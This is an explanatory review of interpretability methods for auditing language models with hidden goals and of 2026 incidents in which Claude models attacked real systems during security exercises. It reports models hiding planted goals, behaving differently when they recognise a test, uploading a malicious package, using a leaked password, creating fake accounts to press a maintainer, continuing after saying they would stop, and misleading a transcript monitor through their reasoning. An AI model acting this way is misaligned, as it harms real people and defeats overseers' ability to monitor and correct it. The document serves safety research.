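The oracle was trained on about a million examples with known answers. In training, it answered questions about a model's instructions, classified texts, and predicted the words before or after the point where the activations came from. None of the training examples used activations from a model with a planted secret.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracle on such models. Twenty versions of Gemma 2 9B gave users hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier white-box method. In another test, Llama 3.3 70B followed coded instructions that it would not reveal, and the oracle identified them in 59 per cent of cases, compared with 52 per cent. In two of three such tests, the oracles matched or beat the best black-box method.

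Activation oracles did much worse in an independent test. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, found that 49.4 per cent of an oracle's answers about reasoning problems were vague or generic. They also suspected that many correct answers came from "text inversion", in which the oracle reconstructs the nearby text from the activations and uses that text to answer.

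To check, they collected 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that a model wrote both when solving a complete problem and when solving a version that lacked a necessary figure. The words were identical, so only the model's internal state could show which version it was working on. The oracle gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases. It never identified the missing information, and it reported that something was missing in 59 per cent of the cases where nothing was missing.

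An oracle can also answer from what it learned in training. When Jakkli and colleagues asked about topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle's answers sometimes revealed more without activations than with them. The secret-word test largely avoids both problems, since the word was not in the text and the oracle was fine-tuned from a model that had not been given it. The oracle had one clear success in Jakkli and colleagues' tests, detecting weak steering towards pirate talk before a reader could see any change in the text.

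Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), again including Nanda, replied to part of this criticism in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. They found that some oracles answer "No" to almost everything, which hides a real difference in how likely they are to say "Yes". On one test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), an oracle's accuracy was 50 per cent, the same as guessing, but its AUROC was 0.83. This may not explain the earlier result, because Jakkli and colleagues had already measured AUROC on their own sycophancy test and found it was only 0.60.

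A more practical improvement is to ask the same question several times. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6 per cent of the time. Bauer and colleagues took ten answers per case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed. This left 19.4 per cent of cases, and the agreed answer was right in 94.3 per cent of them. An investigator would therefore get the right word in about 18 per cent of all cases, a wrong one in about 1 per cent, and no answer in the rest.

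### Natural language autoencoders

A question can suggest its own answer. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, need no question. They consist of two language models. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a short text z, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation, R(z). Training makes the two activations as similar as possible by minimising the average of

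‖h − R(z)‖²

If the reconstructor can recover the activation from the text, the text must carry much of the same information. The formula doesn't require the text to be readable, so both models first train on summaries written by Claude. Without that step, some early versions produced garbled text that the reconstructor could still use. The finished NLAs explained 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations.

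Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method on the model that secretly tried to please its reward model. The investigator was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no information about the original game. The researchers trained an NLA and an SAE on general text that excluded the Oxford documents. Anthropic reports that, without access to the model's training data, agents found the hidden goal in 12 to 15 per cent of runs with the NLA and in under 3 per cent without it, even when they had other interpretability tools.

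This is better evidence for interpretability than the original game, because the agents could not have won by searching the training data. But the agents still failed in at least 85 per cent of runs, and some of the researchers' choices probably helped them. The researchers read a layer where earlier work on this model had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer produced text about particular biases but not about reward models, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the marking scheme to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, after finding that the old scheme gave it too little.

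The verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already held knowledge of the Oxford study. This is legitimate in an audit, since an auditor could also build a verbalizer from a copy of a production model. But it makes it harder to tell whether a statement came from the activation or from the verbalizer's weights.

The Jacobian lens, which lists words that an activation makes a model more likely to produce, gave similar clues. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues report that the lens showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in another trained to write malicious code. These words fit the planted behaviours well, but they are weaker evidence than a blind test because people who know the answer can easily pick out the relevant words from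 a long list.

### False claims in readable explanations

NLAs often produce false statements. For a poem about a rabbit, one NLA's output mentioned a line about a white jacket that was not in the text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that for Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, 64 per cent of claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 28 per cent of claims about particular people or things and 24 per cent of claims about details.

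The post also describes an experiment on how much the starting summaries matter. The researchers trained one NLA for the small model Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way and another on summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. Although 99.3 per cent of the second NLA's claims were false or implausible, it explained 68 per cent of the variance, against 70 per cent for the first. Even for the normal NLA, the share of plausible claims fell from 21 to 7.6 per cent during the main stage of training.

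The two probably scored so similarly because a few true words contained most of the information. Even the false summaries usually included the correct last word of the text. A third NLA, trained only on the part of each summary about the last word, explained 67 per cent of the variance.

Training removes some kinds of nonsense. When the researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every starting summary, the sentence soon disappeared from the NLA's output. It was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. But a false statement that varies with the activation can help the reconstructor, so training may leave it in. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes the same problem, in which a reconstruction depends on false statements.

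Reconstructing an activation well from a text shows only that the text is enough to identify the activation, just as a nickname can identify a person without describing them accurately. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) contrasts such reconstruction with the experiment on the Dallas prompt, which could have proved the researchers' claim about the "Texas" features wrong.

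Supporters can point to two checks in the original paper by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. Removing true claims from an explanation harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones, and true claims were more likely to recur at neighbouring tokens. Both are only rough guides to whether a given claim is true. The researchers advise looking for repeated themes and confirming them by other methods. A tool that is often wrong can still give an investigator ideas to test, but it is much less suitable as evidence that a model has or lacks a hidden goal.

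The success rates in these games provide little information about false positives. In AuditBench, every model has something to find, and an investigator can make nine wrong guesses without penalty if the tenth is right. To estimate the false positive rate, researchers would need to include models with nothing planted and count how many an investigator reports as having a hidden goal.

Newer versions reduce the errors. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) scores a text by how well it narrows down the range of possible activations, instead of how well it predicts a single one. In tests on Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, this kept the explanations as useful while slowing the growth of false claims during training. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) also reduced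 false claims, and improved results on auditing tasks with an NLA that can read several layers and positions. It found that some auditing scores can rise early in training but fall if training continues for long. Reconstruction accuracy is therefore an unreliable guide to an NLA's usefulness, as Google DeepMind researchers had found with SAEs.

### From planted behaviours to real ones

A planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that arises naturally. Researchers usually plant it by fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that this changes a small, readable part of a model's activations. A natural fault might be spread more widely. To make their test harder, Karvonen and colleagues used secret-word models whose fine-tuning data was 90 per cent ordinary conversation, but they still describe these models as simpler than ones that have gone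 through full training.

Planted faults could also be harder to find than natural ones. The models in AuditBench were trained not to confess, while a model with a natural fault may have no tendency to hide it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls it unclear whether a tool's advantage on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones. The spread of results within AuditBench supports this caution. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours.

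An auditing game ends when the investigator submits a report, so it tests whether they can find a cause but not whether they can correct it. In the experiment with the reward-model goal, NLAs helped agents identify the goal but did not significantly increase the number of biased habits they found, so knowing the cause did not noticeably help them predict its effects. To test control, researchers would suppress the mechanism the investigator identified, check whether the 47 habits disappeared and other behaviour stayed the same, and compare the result with retraining the model on good answers.

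Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did use NLAs to change behaviour in a different setting. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number. The researchers then replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the NLA's description of the activation at the end of the formula. They converted both versions of the description back into activations and added the difference to the model's activation at that token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random edit.

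The edited description did not tell the model to choose an odd number, so the edit probably changed how the model represented the reward. But whether the unedited model chose even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public interface. The edit beat a random edit on one prompt, which puts the result between levels 1 and 2 on the scale of evidence for control. Also, unlike a hidden goal, which is stored in the weights, the incentive was written in the model's instructions, where anyone could have deleted it.

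## Observations from use on deployed models

A developer that audits its own model before release has no known answer to check its findings against. It can only compare the results of different methods and watch how the model behaves afterwards. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's reports on its own Claude models. Outsiders can test how those models behave, but they cannot repeat Anthropic's measurements of the models' activations.

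Reading, diagnosis and control of a model can each succeed without the others. Reading means stating what the model's activations represent at some moment, for example that the current task is a test. Diagnosis means finding what caused a behaviour, and control means changing that behaviour.

### Internal measurements in system cards

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which describes the model's abilities, risks and safety tests, reports an experiment done before the model's release in 2025. Researchers suppressed the model's recognition that it was being tested, and this brought out misaligned behaviour.

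Later audits also used natural language autoencoders (NLAs). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs helped diagnose safety-relevant behaviours in Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The NLAs also suggested that the model sometimes treated a situation as an evaluation without saying so. The researchers checked these findings with other interpretability techniques and by varying the prompts.

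In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards respectively. Anthropic reported in the system card that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its activations showed it recognised these actions as transgressive at the time. According to a summary of the card by Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, the model showed unspoken awareness of being graded in about 24 per cent of training episodes in coding environments with a high risk of cheating, and this awareness affected how it presented its work more than the code itself.

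Despite these readings, Anthropic (2026) rated the model's alignment risk as "very low". In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported "no new concerning alignment properties". Six days later, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" because of such incidents, and released the model. The earlier readings had already suggested that Mythos 5 would knowingly overstep, but Anthropic changed the rating in response to observed conduct.

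*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic chose between two versions of Mythos 5. Only one was trained with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. The version trained without them scored slightly worse on alignment evaluations, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. The paper attributes the choice to evaluation scores and usability, and does not mention evidence from activations.

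Anthropic measured evaluation awareness across its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, which came out in November. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the procedure. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings from those tools connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

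The judge inferred the connection to a choice from the readings, not from an intervention. cheema objects that the card has little or no information about how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, so readers cannot tell how much to discount its good results.

Anthropic continued to rate the risk as low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees, but describes Anthropic's risk ratings in general as "ultimately" a "function of vibes". The evaluator METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 before release, but this was not an independent check on the internal measurements, because METR assessed the model's ability to do AI research and Anthropic could review and edit the published summary.

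### Whether good behaviour depends on recognising a test

Researchers can test the effect of evaluation awareness directly, as they did with Sonnet 4.5. In general terms, the experiment has four steps:

1. Find directions in the activations that distinguish situations the model treats as tests from other situations.
2. Run the model on scenarios that give it an opportunity to misbehave.
3. Run the same scenarios with those directions suppressed.
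4. Compare the rates of misbehaviour, and repeat the comparison with unrelated edits of the same size.

If a model misbehaves more only when researchers suppress its test-related directions, it was probably behaving better because it recognised the test. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic also ran this kind of experiment on Claude Mythos Preview.

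The Jacobian lens gives similar evidence. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that, in alignment tests, the lens sometimes showed words the model had not written, such as "fake" and "fictional". Removing the directions for those words could make the model behave maliciously when it had not otherwise done so.

The word "fictional" also appeared when a model was playing a character other than Claude. Suppressing it might therefore remove the distinction between role-play and sincere action, along with any recognition of a test. A model that then behaves badly may be following the scenario's script more literally. Researchers could check this by suppressing the same words during harmless role-play and seeing what else changes.

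A single line in a prompt can make a model more aware that it is being tested, without direct intervention on its activations. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. In a task designed to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a few days and covered one environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

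Removing evaluation awareness through the prompt is much harder than suppressing a direction in the model's activations. A more realistic test can still contain clues, and a statement that the test is real may itself seem suspicious. Suppressing a direction avoids this problem, which is one of the better arguments for using model internals in safety testing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) listed among the limitations of its assessment the possibility that evaluation awareness was more common than the company believed.

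Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. In Anthropic's simulated security exercises, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, and in every such run its written reasoning treated the situation as fake in some way. A model may behave better when its reasoning identifies a test of its conduct, but may not hold back when that reasoning treats the victims as simulated. A single score for evaluation awareness combines these cases, so a rise from 36 to 43 per cent does not show whether audits make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

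### Probes in production

Probes are the easiest internal method to run continuously, because they read activations the model already computes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (January 2026), Google DeepMind researchers reported on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Existing designs did badly when inputs were much longer than the training examples. New designs handled long inputs better, but the probes also needed more varied training data to work across other kinds of input. Pairing a probe with a language model prompted to classify the text gave high accuracy while using little compute. The researchers say their findings informed probes that Google now uses in public versions of Gemini.

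Anthropic's safeguards against cyber misuse include probe classifiers. Anthropic ran them on transcripts from three of the 2026 security incidents, leaving out the instructions and scoring only the model's actions. The classifiers flagged more than 40 per cent of turns in each incident, and one flagged turn is enough to end a session. Anthropic had switched these safeguards off during the exercises, as is standard for cyber evaluations, because they would also have blocked the legitimate work.

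Such a probe controls what reaches the user without changing how the model produces it. It detects the topic of hacking, so it would flag a permitted exercise as readily as an attack on a stranger. This is useful protection, but a developer who wants a model to take part in security exercises without attacking real companies needs something that distinguishes the two.

### The 2026 cybersecurity incidents

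The incidents gave researchers a behaviour to study that nobody had planted. Anthropic found four such incidents in its own records, each in an exercise where a Claude model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it. One belonged to a security company and leaked a password, which the model used to enter that company's live database. Throughout, the model described the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning.

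Separately, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran one exercise 122 times with several models and found 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI had deliberately left internet access on. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that UK AISI's researchers were not yet sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

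On 30 July, Anthropic said that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it took them for part of the simulation. This conclusion about the model's internal state relied on the model's own words. Anthropic withdrew it in September after examining the transcripts with several methods, including interpretability tools.

### What the activations suggested

Anthropic used two such tools, NLAs and the template lens (T-lens), on the incidents. The T-lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word in ordinary text. A high score for "perhaps", for example, suggests doubt even if the model writes a confident sentence.

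| Reading | How often it appeared | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| T-lens: words of doubt where Mythos 5 called the environment simulated | 11.6% of token positions | 8.2% in matched text |
| NLA: the environment is real, where Mythos 5 called it simulated | 44 of 234 actions (19%) | None given |
| NLA: rationalising, in answers where Mythos 5 denied causing harm | 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) | None given |
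| NLA: rationalising, in answers where a research model said it would stop but continued | 10 of 210 answers (5%) | No reliable signal in answers where it stopped |

The research model in the last row is an unreleased Anthropic model that broke into an outside system in another of the incidents.

Anthropic concludes only that these readings "weakly" suggest a gap between what Mythos 5 wrote and its internal state. That caution seems right, because the difference in the first row is only 3.4 percentage points, and the 19 per cent in the second is hard to interpret without knowing how often the NLA would describe the environment as real when the model was working in a simulation. NLAs make many false statements about details, and one could occur at any of the many tokens in each action. Anthropic excluded cases where nearby text mentioned reality, but that addresses a different source of error.

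The word "real" is also ambiguous. When Mythos 5 wrote about a simulated payment page, the NLA's text described a real checkout page with a button for paying one dollar. That might mean the model represented the page as part of the outside world, or only that a working page had loaded.

Anthropic points out a similar problem with the rationalisation signals. One NLA explanation described the model as "building a justification for continuing". The NLA may have just been describing the text, since in those answers the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated, and it would probably have continued afterwards.

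The comparison in the last row could be the most informative, but its value depends on how often the research model stopped. 225 answers included a statement that the model would not proceed against real targets, and in 210 of them it continued anyway. If the comparison group was the other 15, a signal with a true rate of 5 per cent would be absent from all of them about half the time.

### Checking the diagnosis with edited transcripts

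Anthropic's researchers intervened on the text in this investigation by cutting a transcript at a chosen point, changing the evidence given to the model, and rerunning the model many times to see what it did next. They did not edit activations, so their readings remain associational evidence.

One experiment began just before Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package. When the researchers added signs that the internet was real, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45 per cent. The model's stated view of the situation therefore had little effect on its actions, which counts against the explanation Anthropic gave in July.

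A blunter message, stating that the host was live on the public internet, did stop the model from uploading the package by the original route, though in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. Reminders of the task's limits worked best when they were recent. The model stopped in 90 per cent of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 40 per cent when three of its own turns followed the reminder, and in none without a reminder.

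Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown each result from the incident by itself, took 79 per cent of the results as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly did so for about 1 per cent of its actions. The model could evidently recognise the signs, but the preceding context changed how it interpreted them.

These experiments support Anthropic's diagnosis of "biased reasoning" and "recklessness" much better than the activations do. But the edited transcripts still contained the model's earlier misconduct, which may have encouraged more of it, and language models graded most of the results. Anthropic trusts both reruns and interpretability less than written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions, because researchers have more experience interpreting the latter.

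Outside researchers reached a similar conclusion without using activations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt UK AISI's exercise as a simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. It also gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. Separately, Anthropic has given METR access to transcripts and employees for an independent investigation of the four incidents that Anthropic itself found.

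Anthropic's later models took severely harmful actions less often in simulated exercises. Opus 5 did so in 31 per cent of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent, against 82 per cent for Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the newer models improved because of training or because they recognised that they were being evaluated. Suppressing the internal directions that represent this recognition, in the same exercises, could help to settle the question. This would be more useful than taking more readings of the models' internals, because the two explanations predict different results.

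### How Anthropic tried to correct the behaviour

The corrections came from training and monitoring. Anthropic compared the released Mythos 5 with a version trained on more of the exercises that reward a model for respecting limits. Both were trained from the same checkpoint, taken midway through training. A language model scored the checkpoint and both versions for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. The checkpoint averaged about 5.2, the released model 4.1, and the version with more exercises 2.8.

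The researchers got this result without locating biased reasoning inside the model, and they still do not know its cause. They searched the training data and found that Mythos 5 had excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that they were simulated in about 0.025 per cent of episodes. Most of these episodes came from a small group of computer-use tasks in which the intended solution was unavailable. The excuses became rarer during training, so training does not seem to have steadily rewarded them.

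Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. One monitor, a prompted language model, reviews transcripts afterwards. Another, called auto mode, decides whether to block each action before it happens.

| Incident | Review of transcripts | Actions blocked by auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Flagged about 1% of actions | 66% |
| Opus 4.7 | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | 55% |
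| Unreleased research model | Flagged the incident, after the model wrote about harm it had caused | 7% |

The first monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. When the researchers hid the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half the actions. Hiding the reasoning would not help with the research model, because nothing in that model's actions alone warranted a flag.

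### Anthropic's change of priorities

Failures like these are one reason Anthropic gives for changing its interpretability research. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term plan to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the past year it has moved towards work that could affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Two of its main aims are to detect misalignment that a model does not put into words and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team also continues basic research, at several levels of abstraction, on how models think and generalise.

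Lindsey's first reason is that written reasoning may be becoming a less reliable guide to what models do. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's, which supports the same worry, though the evidence is from text rather than activations. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also supports it, reporting from pre-release testing that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening.

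The other main reason is the demand for investigations. Lindsey argues that these often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and that interpretability is a natural way to find out. The September investigation shows why Anthropic wants such a tool. It also shows that current tools are far from providing a firm answer, since the most convincing evidence came from edited transcripts.

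Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, after sparse autoencoders did worse than simpler methods in its tests. Lindsey argues mainly from urgency and does not claim that full explanation is impossible. The new aims are mostly to read what is happening inside models and diagnose problems. A monitor that detected unspoken misalignment would let Anthropic stop a model in time, but the company would still need a way to change the model's behavior, and in 2026 it relied on training for that.
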